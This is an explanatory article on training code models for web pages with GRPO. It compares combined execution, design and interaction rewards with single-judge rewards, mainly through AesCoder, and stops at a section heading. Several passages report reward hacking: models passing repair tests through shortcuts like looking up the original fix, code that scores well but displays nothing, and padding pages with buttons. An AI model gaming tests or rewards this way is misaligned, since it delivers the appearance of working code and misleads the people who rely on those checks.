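# Training code models with combined execution, design and interaction rewards, compared with a single reward model

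## How code models learn from rewards, and why web pages are hard to score

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the results of its actions and making the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. Developers use it to improve the code written by large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model being trained is called the *policy model*. It receives a prompt, such as a request for a pizza restaurant's website, and writes several complete attempts. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and its score is its *reward*.

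In this phase, the policy model learns only from the rewards. A function that sorts a list is easy to score reliably by running it on some lists and comparing the output with the right answers. A web page is harder to score because it has no right answer to compare with, and people judge it by looking at it and using it. Researchers have tried two kinds of reward for web pages. One combines separate checks on whether the code runs, how the page looks, and whether it responds to clicks and keys. The other is a single score from one model. Which kind the policy model learns more from depends a good deal on how training uses rewards to update the model.

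### Imitation first

Before applying reinforcement learning to code, developers usually train the model in two other stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next token (a word, or a fragment of a word or of code) in a huge body of text. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, they collect pairs of requests and good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that both stages use the same loss, which is the quantity training tries to lower. The data differ, and during fine-tuning developers mask the request so that the model learns to predict only the answer.

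Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* for AesCoder, a pair of models with 4 and 7 billion parameters that write web pages and charts. Their fine-tuning set contains 158,000 charts and 200,000 web pages, all with machine-written code. For each page request, two much larger models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, each wrote a page. GPT-5 then scored images of both, and the higher-scoring page went into the set. GPT-5's scores therefore influenced AesCoder before the reward training began.

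*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two limits of training code models by imitation. First, the model always continues from correct code during fine-tuning but from its own code in use, so an early mistake leads to later ones. Second, similarity to a reference program is a poor measure of whether a program works, because a program can share hardly a line with the reference and run perfectly, or differ from it by one character and crash.

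A third difference is the weight given to each piece of training text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows this by writing several training methods as one formula, in which each method makes some text more or less likely, depending on the weight. Supervised fine-tuning always uses a weight of 1, because every example is meant to be copied. In reinforcement learning the weight depends on the reward and can be negative, so the model can learn from its own bad pages as well as from good pages written by others.

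### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath*, a project on mathematical reasoning, also introduced the training method that Xiao and colleagues later used for web pages: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. One step goes as follows. The policy model writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath* and 8 in AesCoder. A scorer gives each rollout *i* a reward $r_i$. Training then computes how far each reward lies above or below the average of its own group, in standard deviations:

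$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the *advantage* of rollout *i*. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. The updated model then writes the next groups of rollouts, for new prompts. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

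Every token in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage. If a page of several thousand tokens has one broken line, the update still pushes the probability of every token on the page in the same direction.

Suppose the policy model writes four pages for the pizza restaurant, and all four get a reward of 0.8. The mean is 0.8, so every difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy updates, gives the version with a small constant in the denominator, which prevents this. All four advantages are then zero, and the main term of the update vanishes. The same would happen if all four pages got 0.1, so the model learns nothing from a group's rewards when they are all equal, whether high or low.

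Now suppose the four pages get 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the first page and less likely to produce the last.

Some changes to the rewards in that second group don't affect the advantages. Adding 5 to every reward leaves them the same, so a lenient scorer and a strict one have the same effect on training if they space the pages alike. Shrinking the spread, to 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68, also leaves the advantages at +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This is more worrying, because when four pages are about equally good, a random error of 0.02 in the scorer can push the model as strongly as a real difference of 0.2.

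Groups whose rollouts all score the same are common in practice. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system, reports that the number of prompts whose rollouts are all correct keeps growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch contribute to training. The system therefore samples more prompts than the batch needs and discards those that every rollout got right or every rollout got wrong. With this change, training reached the same performance faster.

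A reward is useful only to the extent that it separates rollouts *for the same prompt*. Suppose the four restaurant pages look equally good, but the order button doesn't work on two of them. A score based on screenshots would rate all four the same, so the model would learn nothing from them. A reward that also counts working buttons would rate the two functioning pages higher.

### Keeping the update in bounds

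GRPO does not let the model run as far as the advantages would take it. For each token, training compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. Call this ratio $\rho$. Leaving out the averaging over tokens and rollouts, the quantity that training maximises is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

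The clip in the first term limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Xiao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, so the term stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token from a good page once it has risen by half, and decreases for a token from a bad page once it has halved. If the probability has moved the wrong way, down for a good page or up for a bad one, the full correction still applies.

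The second term penalises the policy model for drifting from a fixed reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as $x - \log x - 1$, where *x* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.001.

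Training includes the penalty partly because scorers have flaws. A policy model in training can find outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The penalty limits this by keeping the model close to the starting model. AesCoder's penalty was so light that its training depended more on the quality of the reward.

The scorer also has to be automatic, because training needs more scores than a panel of people could keep up with. Each step of AesCoder's training used 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, so 512 pages had to be scored before the model could be updated. The whole stage ran for about seven days on a machine with eight GPUs.

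### Where the number comes from

Automatic rewards for language models come from three sources, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up two of them.

Rules and tests are the oldest kind of reward. A script compiles the program, runs it on known inputs, or checks that the output has the required form. Developers write the rule, and the computer applies it the same way every time. Lambert and many others call these "verifiable rewards".

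A *trained reward model* is a language model that developers have refitted to output a single number. The usual recipe starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer people preferred. If the model gives the preferred answer a score $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, the recipe takes the probability of that preference to be

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

and training adjusts the model so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap counts: adding 10 to all scores changes nothing. *DeepSeekMath* points out that this suits GRPO, which likewise only compares answers to the same prompt. The training data need not come from human taste, either. In *DeepSeekMath* itself the reward model learned from rule-based checks of whether answers were correct.

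An *LLM judge* is a general language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, that follows written instructions to return a score without being trained for that task. Developers write a rubric, which might assign some points for following the request and some for appearance, and can change the criteria by editing the text. Papers often call an LLM judge a "reward model" too, but its score depends on the prompt and the general model's tendencies, while a trained reward model's score reflects the preferences or correctness labels it was trained on.

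Tests, LLM judges and human experts all have weaknesses as sources of reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares verifiers on whether they can be used at scale, how much of the user's intention they capture, and whether they stay reliable as the model being trained learns to exploit them. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only a small part of what the user wanted. LLM judges capture more and also scale well, but a model that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Human experts capture the user's intention faithfully and are hard to fool, but they are far too slow. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training for models that operate software through its screen, sorts rewards into the same three sources and reports that researchers are moving towards rewards with several tiers because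 of the tension between reliability and scale.

### The first rewards for code

Early work scored programs using compilers and unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program returns the expected output for a given input. In CodeRL, Le and colleagues at Salesforce Research gave a program −1.0 if it failed to compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed them all. Their models set a record in 2022 by solving, at the first attempt, just over 2% of the problems in APPS, a collection that includes competition-level tasks.

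The scale was coarse. A program that passed nine tests out of ten got −0.3, the same as one that passed none. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, added a reward that rises with the share of tests passed:

$$r = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \text{share passed}$$

RLTF gave a program that passed nine out of ten tests a reward of 0.87. CodeRL and RLTF both predate GRPO, but under a group-relative method this finer scale would also break ties between programs that all fail some tests. RLTF also used the location of an error to assign penalties. If the interpreter traced a crash to one line, such as one with an undefined variable, only that line was penalized. If the program ran out of time or called itself endlessly, the penalty applied to the whole program. RLTF trained online, on programs that the current model had just written, while CodeRL used samples collected beforehand.

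### Why web pages escape the tests

Unit tests suit algorithms because the request largely determines the correct output. Models can still cheat on them, however. When the Qwen Team trained a model on software repairs without monitoring its behaviour, 28.57% of its attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, passed the tests while using shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Still, if a sorting function passes its tests without such shortcuts, the result covers most of what people want to know about the function.

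A request for a restaurant website leaves most of the design open. One rollout may put the order form in a pop-up window and another on a separate page, with different labels and code, so a test written in advance has no definite button to click. Even the most basic check is ambiguous, because browsers display HTML (the language that describes a page's content) despite many structural and syntactic errors.

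*The Verification Horizon* notes that error-free page code can still produce an ugly page, broken animations or wrong responses to the user. Conversely, *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of training small models to build multi-page websites, warns that a visually perfect interface can hide broken event handlers, the code that makes a button do something. A working button and a broken one can look identical in a screenshot, so telling them apart requires pressing the button and checking what changed.

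The Qwen Team's own grading gives a rough idea of how much of a web page ordinary tests cannot check. The team broke each of 671 web development requests into a checklist, with an average of 25.9 items. About 45% of the items concern function or technical soundness, and the rest concern content, visual quality, layout and ease of use. These counts don't measure how much each item matters to a user, but if a reward ignored more than half of the list, the policy model could fail those items without losing any reward.

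### Two designs

The first design, a *combined reward*, checks for each kind of failure separately. An *execution check* tests whether the code is valid, builds or renders. A *static design score* rates an image of the finished page, usually with an LLM judge. An *interactive test* clicks, types or plays through the page and judges how it responds. It may use a *GUI agent*, a model that reads screenshots and operates the page with clicks and keystrokes. A formula then combines the results, because GRPO needs one number per rollout. Jiang and colleagues rejected GUI agents as too expensive and too noisy, and counted error messages from the running site instead.

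The second design, a *single-judge reward*, uses the score from one trained reward model or one LLM judge as the whole reward. It is simpler and cheaper to run, but the code model gets no training signal about anything that scorer misses.

AesCoder is the main case for comparing combined rewards with a single reward model because Xiao and colleagues trained it both ways, using the same GRPO procedure. One version learned from execution, design and interaction rewards, while the other learned only from a prompted judge's scores for following the request, visual design and structure. The version trained with the combined reward scored higher on the team's own benchmark.

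## Checking that the code runs

The execution check usually comes first in a combined reward. It tests whether the policy model's raw output, which may be a complete page, half a page or a sentence of chat, contains usable code. Some developers accept well-formed HTML, while others require a project that builds, starts and displays something.

### AesCoder's syntax check

In AesCoder, a script first looks for a block of HTML in the policy model's output, because the model often writes an introductory sentence before the code. If it finds none, it treats the whole output as HTML. It then runs HTMLHint, which checks the HTML against a list of rules. The page gets +1 if it satisfies every rule and −1 otherwise.

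Xiao and colleagues switched on about a dozen rules. Some catch broken markup, such as an opening tag with no closing tag. Some enforce good practice by requiring a page title, a declared language, and alternative text for people who can't see the images. Others are close to style preferences, such as lowercase tag names and double quotes around attribute values. Using capitals in tag names doesn't change how a browser displays the page.

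Xiao and colleagues call this component the "execution agent", but HTMLHint only reads the file as text and doesn't execute the page. None of the rules tests whether the page's JavaScript works, so a page whose script crashes on its first line can still get +1. They stop at syntax because, they argue, browsers tolerate so many errors that strict execution checking doesn't suit HTML. Python tolerates fewer errors, and for the charts in their fine-tuning data they ran the code and kept only programs that finished without errors.

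### Building and opening the page

Other systems run the code. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for generated web interfaces and a training method, VisRL, that also scores pages by running them. For ordinary web interfaces, the policy model writes a component in React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces. A browser can't open the component directly, so a script creates a project around it with Next.js, a framework for React sites. The script then installs packages, compiles the project and opens the result in a browser. A compilation error, a crash or a timeout counts as a build failure. The time limits are 300 seconds for installation, 360 for the build and 60 for loading the page.

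A failed rollout could therefore waste several minutes, so before building anything, VisRL filters out code that is almost certain to fail: code without a default export (the statement that tells Next.js which component to show), code with an obviously malformed structure, and code so long that the model probably ran out of room before finishing it. When Tsai and colleagues trained without the filter, the resulting model's build failure rate was 49.53% instead of 36.10%, and its accuracy on their benchmark was 39.00% instead of 41.80%. The effect is surprisingly large for a step that mostly skips code that would have failed anyway. They attribute it to more stable and efficient training but don't trace the cause further.

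WebGen-R1 also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more. Jiang and colleagues first look for the required files, commands and exports, and only then install, build and open the site. They also give the policy model a tested React template, which prevents many failures. The template already includes the build settings and the routing between pages, so the model can't break them and writes only the parts that vary from site to site.

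A project can build successfully and still show a blank screen. *WebVibe* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to rebuild multi-page websites from screenshots, checks for this with a *render gate*. A page gets a reward of zero unless the output is complete, React can load it without a runtime error, and visible content appears.

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) uses screenshots instead. It takes one when the page has loaded and two more at one-second intervals. If any of the three is invalid, because the page failed to render or took too long, the reward is zero.

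### Why failing pages get no other score

All these systems use the check as a gate, so a page that fails it gets no reward for its looks or behaviour. One benefit is that no computation is spent on scoring the looks and behaviour of failed pages. In AesCoder, only pages that pass the check go to GPT-5 for a design score and to a GUI agent running on GPT-4o for an interactive test. ReLook used 32 of its 64 training GPUs to run the model that judges screenshots.

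The gate also stops broken output from earning points by looking plausible. ReLook's judge reads the code as well as the screenshots, so it might give a good score to well-written code that displays nothing. Li and colleagues introduced the zero-reward rule to prevent this form of reward hacking. In their ablation, adding the rule raised the trained model's score from 24.89 to 25.84 out of 100 on a 300-task sample of ArtifactsBench, a benchmark of visual and interactive programs. This gain is modest compared with the 3.3 points from introducing the visual reward.

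WebVibe's gate deals with a different problem. After supervised fine-tuning, the models sometimes repeated the same piece of code until they reached their output limit, leaving an incomplete page that fails the gate. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 27.76 to 39.77 on Vision2Web, a benchmark made by another team, and Jiang, Xia and colleagues attribute the gain to the gate failing these pages. This is plausible, but the same reward also scored function and appearance, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

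In one clear failure, a user asked AesCoder for a website about 1+1 and the model answered "2". The output scored −1, and neither of the later tests ran.

### Good pages that fail

Another of AesCoder's failure cases is harder to defend. The prompt asked for a simple personal website, and the model gave the site's "Contact" and "Follow Me" sections the same id, a label that code uses to find one particular element. The HTML standard requires every id on a page to be unique, so HTMLHint rejected the page and the reward was −1, although the page looks normal in the screenshot.

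Xiao and colleagues defend the verdict by arguing that the gate teaches the model to write valid HTML and stops it from making up for incorrect code with good looks. They have a point, since a duplicated id can cause faults, such as a menu link to the second section jumping to the first. But the penalty is disproportionate. In another of their examples, a restaurant page with clashing colours, tiny text and no interactive elements passed the syntax check and received a total reward of −0.512, which was higher than the reward for the normal-looking page with a repeated label.

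A rejection also changes what the model learns from the rest of the group. Suppose seven of eight pages pass the gate, with rewards evenly spaced from 0.45 to 0.75. On their own, the best would have an advantage of +1.5 and the worst −1.5. Now add an eighth page with a reward of −1:

| Page | Advantage without the rejected page | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|
| Best page that passed | +1.50 | +0.65 |
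| Worst page that passed | −1.50 | +0.09 |
| Rejected page | – | −2.61 |

Training now slightly encourages the worst page that passed, and differences in quality among the seven passing pages count for less than a fifth of what they did before. This is a reasonable priority if the eighth page was truly broken. But if its only fault was a repeated id, training pushes hardest against a page that most visitors would have found acceptable, and discourages the good code in it too.

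Checks that build the project also reject some working code, because the result depends on the test environment as well as the code. Missing packages were one of the four main types of build failure that Tsai and colleagues found. For example, the code might import a set of icons that the test project doesn't contain. Their prompt partly causes this problem, because it tells the model to install any additional packages but also to return only the React code and leave the project's dependency files alone. The same component might work in a project that already had the icons.

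The results also suggest that the format matters a lot. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, failed to produce a working build for 30.37% of the ordinary web interfaces, which it had to write as React components. It had no build failures on interactive 3D simulations, which it wrote as standalone HTML files. The comparison isn't clean because the tasks differ, but the 3D simulations are not the easier task.

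Security restrictions can also break a page that would work for a user. ReLook opens pages in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that protects the training machines from the model's code. The sandbox has no network access and blocks pop-up dialogs and scripts from other sites, so a page that loads a charting library from the web could fail there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbox may not reflect the variety of real devices and conditions.

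Timeouts are another source of error, since a page may be slow because of its code or because the server is busy. *OpenWebRL* (2026), a project that trains models to operate websites, offers a way to separate the two. It gives a rollout with malformed commands a score of zero, but lets developers remove a rollout from training if the judge timed out or the infrastructure failed. Removing these rollouts keeps the model from learning to avoid code that had nothing wrong with it.

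### Broken pages that pass

A lax check causes the opposite problem. Standalone HTML builds very easily, so a successful build is weak evidence that the page works. All of Claude Sonnet 4's 3D simulations built successfully, but when a GUI agent tried them out, 49.66% of the outcomes were "no completion".

Even WebVibe's stricter gate distinguishes poorly between models once most of their pages open. Jiang, Xia and colleagues tested models on 200 websites, checking whether each page passed the gate and how many of its links and controls worked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the gate 97.5% of the time but scored only 35.41 out of 100 for function. Their own 9-billion-parameter model passed 97.0% of the time and scored 72.00. Training on websites from the same pipeline as the test gave their model an advantage, but the pass rates still didn't reflect the twofold difference in function.

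Error messages reveal some faults that a gate misses. In WebGen-R1, a site that builds but produces errors in the browser can still earn points for its appearance, and loses only a separate bonus for running cleanly. This is a milder penalty than rejecting the site, but training still favors code that runs without errors. Many faults, however, produce no error message. If the policy model adds an order button without the code to handle clicks, clicking the button does nothing and the browser reports no error.

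### When every rollout fails

A gate also prevents GRPO from learning from a prompt when all eight rollouts fail, because they all get the same reward, whether that is zero or AesCoder's −1.

This matters most early in training. At the start of ReLook's training, only about 40% of pages rendered properly, and Li and colleagues warn that their rule can make rewards sparse at that stage. If every rollout had an independent 40% chance of success, all eight rollouts in a group would fail less than 2% of the time. But prompts vary in difficulty. If each rollout had only a 5% chance on a harder prompt, all eight would fail about two thirds of the time, so the model would get the least guidance on the tasks it finds hardest.

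The simplest remedy is to make the code fail less often. Li and colleagues told the model in every prompt to write code that runs in a browser, and the share of valid pages reached about 80% by the end of training. WebGen-R1's template serves the same purpose.

VisRL instead writes three candidates for each prompt and trains on the best. Each candidate uses a different *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Varying the temperature seems to help beyond the extra attempts. With two candidates, Tsai and colleagues measured 41.53% accuracy when the temperatures differed and 39.00% when both were low. VisRL uses PPO rather than GRPO, so it doesn't need differences within a group, but it still needs some successful pages to learn from.

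When a page fails WebVibe's gate, the reward is zero, but the training system can still use the error log to identify which parts of the code to change.

Another option is to grade failures by how far the attempt got, as CodeRL did by giving programs that failed to compile a lower reward than programs that crashed. Under GRPO, this would restore a training signal to some groups in which every rollout fails. Suppose four rollouts fail to build, and four build but don't render and get a slightly higher reward. The first four get an advantage of −1 and the others +1. Training would then make some broken pages more likely, which helps only if getting further is a step towards a working page.

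## Scoring how the result looks

A page that passes the execution check can still be ugly, hard to read or about the wrong subject. The static design score is meant to catch these faults, and it has most of the weight in AesCoder's reward.

### AesCoder's screenshot judge

Once a page has passed the syntax check, a script opens it in a headless browser, which runs without a visible window, and takes a screenshot of the whole page from top to bottom. GPT-5 receives the screenshot, the user's request and the page's category, such as "Game dev" or "Data visualization". It doesn't see the code, whereas the judge in AesCoder's single-judge run read only the HTML. Xiao and colleagues tell GPT-5 to divide 100 points as follows:

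| Part | Points | What GPT-5 looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the request | 40 | Every requested element is present, and the content fits the request |
| Aesthetics and readability | 30 | A modern, professional look, consistent colours, fonts and spacing, and legible text |
| Structure | 30 | Sections in a logical order that a visitor can follow easily |

GPT-5 also writes about 30 words of feedback, but training uses only the total, so a page that leaves out something the user asked for can get the same reward as a complete page with cramped text. The total is rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The restaurant page with clashing colours and tiny text got 18 points, which became −0.64.

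The prompt instructs GPT-5 to score strictly and reserve 90 or more for pages that are close to perfect, but it doesn't always do this. In one of the team's examples, it gave a pizza restaurant's website 93 points while noting that the page lacked real food photos, had an incomplete ordering process and used some low-contrast text. Leniency alone does no harm under GRPO, but if most decent pages score in the low 90s, the scores do little to distinguish the best page from the others.

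The scoring also favours a particular style, because Xiao and colleagues describe good visual design in terms of modern features such as lighting, transparency and gradients. Those features suit a product launch page better than a page of tax advice, but a policy model can learn to add gradients to both.

### What a screenshot leaves out

One user asked AesCoder for a website to record daily spending. The page looked polished and GPT-5 gave it 81 points, but the "Add Record" button did nothing. GPT-5 is prompted to judge whether the requested elements are "correctly implemented", but a screenshot can't show whether a button works.

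A screenshot also captures a single moment at a single window size. It can't show an animation, a menu that opens when a visitor points at it, or how the layout changes on a phone. Sections that fade in as the visitor scrolls may be missing from the image, so GPT-5 could mark down a page for a gap that no visitor would see.

A general model can struggle to interpret even what is visible. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests models with 2,000 questions about the user experience of app screens. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, answered 65.5% correctly, while a much smaller model trained for the task reached 79.6%. Giving a model more evidence about the page also helps. *WebVR* (2026), a benchmark in which models recreate web pages from videos, compared automatic judges with five interface design experts on 50 tasks. Every judge agreed with the experts most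 often when it received both the code and a video of the page.

VisRL uses a screenshot rubric to estimate how much a page lets the user do. The rubric gives up to two points for visual design, up to two for visible components, and a bonus of up to one point for polish. A page with one to three buttons or input fields gets 0.5 to 1 point for them, and a page with four to eight components gets 1 to 1.5. Tsai and colleagues treat this as a rough measure of complexity and use a separate interactive test to check whether the components work. Without that test, the policy model could raise its score by adding unrequested buttons.

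### Comparing the page with a reference

If the user supplies a design to copy, the scorer only has to measure how closely the page matches it, rather than judge what looks good.

WebVibe has a reference website for every training prompt, because Jiang, Xia and colleagues built each website first and wrote the prompt from it. They saved screenshots of every page and of what appeared after actions such as filtering a list. During training, a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, compares the policy model's version with these screenshots block by block, and the visual score is the average similarity. If the script can't reach a state because a link or filter is broken, that state scores zero. The visual score therefore partly measures function, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the page looks wrong.

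Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *WebRenderBench*, calculate similarity without a judge. A script opens the generated page and the original in a browser and reads the position, size and style of each visible element. It pairs up elements with similar text, or with similar positions and sizes if they contain no text. The layout score of a pair is

$$100\,w\left(1-\frac{|\Delta x|}{W/2}\right)\left(1-\frac{|\Delta y|}{H/2}\right)$$

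where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two elements, *W* and *H* are the width and height of the window, and *w* is a weight that is lower for repeated elements such as list items. In a window of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a heading that sits 96 pixels too far right and 54 pixels too low gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% of the available points. An element that lands in a different part of the page, such as the left instead of the centre, gets nothing.

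A grouping score then measures whether the same number of elements line up as in the original, and a style score compares colours, font sizes and rounded corners. The reward is 60% layout, 20% grouping and 20% style. The calculation takes little compute and always gives the same page the same score, so it adds no random error to the advantages.

Lai and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. On the simplest pages, the model's layout score rose from 13.13 to 33.55 out of 100 and its style score from 37.09 to 52.22. On the most complex pages, its layout score rose only from 1.75 to 2.40. In separate runs, training on style alone led to a style score of 45.10, and training on layout alone led to 45.12. Layout training probably did as well because the script can compare the styles of two elements only after pairing them, and better layout produces more pairs.

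This method is too rigid. A menu with six items where the original has five gets no credit for that group, even if the extra item is useful. The score also doesn't measure whether a change from the original is an improvement.

A model can more easily score well on cruder measures of similarity without copying the design. When Lai and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for overlap between its code and the original's code, the overlap rose more than it did with the layout and style reward, but the layout score on the simplest pages was less than half as high (15.91 against 33.09). CLIP, a model often used to measure how similar two images are overall, gave the two trained models almost equal scores on pages of low to moderate complexity (72.33 and 72.35).

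Most requests for a website come without a reference image. *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from AesCoder, trains models to write slides, posters and dashboards as code, and uses an image generator to draw the missing reference. Image generators often garble text and numbers, so a reward for copying the picture exactly would also reward copying its mistakes. *AesCode* instead turns the request and the picture into a list of yes-or-no questions about particular elements. A vision-language model answers them from a screenshot, and the score is the share of questions that the page passes. Gao and colleagues prefer this to one overall rating because such ratings shift with the wording of the prompt. The drawback is that two pages that pass the same questions get the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

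### Bonuses for richer code

VisRL also gives small rewards for the code itself, without needing a screenshot or a reference. Tsai and colleagues reward features such as a non-trivial component structure, stored state (for example, the contents of a shopping basket) and code that responds to events. They added this term to discourage minimal pages that look fine but do little. It has a weight of 0.1, against 0.6 for the screenshot score and 0.3 for the interactive test.

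The small weight makes sense because code can contain an event handler that does nothing useful. When Tsai and colleagues trained a model on this term alone, its pages usually built successfully but didn't look good and had little working interaction.

### Ranking pages instead of scoring them

In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that absolute scores from vision-language models are too noisy to train on because they depend on the wording of the prompt and the scale. Their model, also called UI2Code^N, turns screenshots into code, and its reward comes from a tournament between the pages it generates. A page that fails to render gets −1. A judge compares the remaining pages two at a time, scoring both against the target design. The higher-scoring page gets one point, or each gets half a point if they tie. The reward for a rendered page is one plus its total points.

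If the judge ranks four pages consistently and without ties, they get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. These points don't depend on whether the judge's scores are generally high (around 90) or low (around 60), as long as it applies the same standard to both pages in a comparison. A group of eight pages contains 28 pairs, but comparing them took only 2.2% of the time of each training step because writing and rendering the pages takes far longer.

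Older evidence supports comparing results in pairs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that the vision-language models of the time agreed well with people when comparing two answers, but poorly when giving scores or ranking a whole batch.

But a ranking discards the size of the differences. Four nearly identical pages get the same scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 as four very different ones unless the judge declares ties, which judges may rarely do. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three vision-language models compared pairs of generated images for how strongly they expressed certain values. A majority of the people rated 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while a majority of the models did so for only 5. Judging values in images differs from judging web pages, but a page judge that also rarely declared ties would give different scores to many pages of about the same quality.

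### Do the judges share people's taste?

Xiao and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgments of visual design using OpenDesign, their own benchmark of 840 web design prompts. About 61% of the prompts are for general websites, and the rest are for games, 3D designs, data visualizations and single interface components. A model writes a page for each prompt, and GPT-5 scores screenshots of the pages with the rubric used in training.

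They first compared OpenDesign's ranking of ten models with that of Design Arena, a platform where a large community votes on web designs. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.98. This and the other figures they report mean that the rankings differ only in swapping third place with fourth and fifth with sixth.

They then took 200 pairs of pages that these models had written for the same prompts. Three professors, seven graduate students and GPT-5 chose the better page in each pair or declared a tie. The human judges agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, while GPT-5 agreed with them 80.9% of the time.

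GPT-5 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, as a judge that sides with the majority would. Ignoring ties, suppose each person picks the more popular page 80.6% of the time. Two people then make the same choice 0.806² + 0.194² = 68.7% of the time, but a judge that always picks the more popular page agrees with a random person 80.6% of the time. GPT-5's result is about as good as a judge could achieve on these pairs.

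Majority taste is a reasonable target, because even professionals disagree about design. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), designers rated user interfaces on eight aspects of their appearance. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.33 for colour to 0.43 for layout. Averaging three designers' ratings raised the score's reliability to between 0.60 and 0.69. Colour was also difficult for LLaVA-13B, an older vision-language model. In *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026), it was right 83% of the time about the visual hierarchy of text, but only 24% of the time about colour contrast.

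Newer judges don't always match people well either. *VisPuzzle* (2026), which builds figures out of several charts, compared a calculated reward with two general models. The calculated reward matched human judgements 80.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 60.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 58.3%. This shows that GPT-5's success on OpenDesign doesn't carry over to every kind of visual judgement, although charts are easier to score with a formula than websites because they have clearer rules of readability.

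### Telling one model's pages apart

Ranking ten models is much easier than the judge's task in training. Apart from AesCoder, the models in Xiao and colleagues' comparison of judges scored from about 48 points (GPT-4o) to 81 (Claude Sonnet 4). The eight pages in a GRPO group come from one model answering one prompt, so they are likely to be much closer in quality.

A benchmark also averages away random errors. Suppose the judge's error on a single page has a standard deviation of 5 points. Over 840 pages, the error in the average is 5/√840, or about 0.17 points, so the judge can easily separate two models that are a point apart. But in training, GPT-5 scores each page once. If one page is truly 2 points better than another, a judge with this error ranks them correctly only about 61% of the time.

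Xiao and colleagues ran OpenDesign five times for each of several trained models, and the average static score had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. If the pages vary independently, the standard deviation for a single page is about 9 points, so a stable average can hide large variation in individual pages' scores. Some of that variation may come from the policy model writing a different page each time and some from GPT-5's inconsistency, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

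A model can still learn from noisy scores. Random errors push it in different directions on different prompts, so they partly cancel out over thousands of groups, while real differences in quality keep pushing it the same way. AesCoder's reward rose steadily during training, which couldn't have happened if the scores had been pure noise.

Consistent errors are more dangerous because they don't cancel out. If GPT-5 scores designs with gradients slightly higher in every group, the policy model will learn to use gradients. To check for this, Xiao and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rescore OpenDesign. It gave higher scores but ranked all eleven models, including AesCoder, in the same order. This makes it less likely that AesCoder had merely learned GPT-5's quirks, but it can't rule out a bias that both judges share. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the three judges agreed with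 each other on 74% of pairs, but their majority verdict matched people's only slightly more often than chance.

A more direct test would ask people to rank several pages that one model made for the same prompt, then check whether the judge ranks them the same way. *TASTE* (2026) comes closer to this than OpenDesign does, although it covers graphic design rather than websites. Five designers ranked four AI-generated designs for each prompt, and vision-language models compared the same designs in pairs. The models matched the designers' majority only 55% to 66% of the time, even after excluding pairs on which the designers tied and verdicts that changed when the two images swapped places. Guessing would have matched it 50% of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

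## Testing the page by using it

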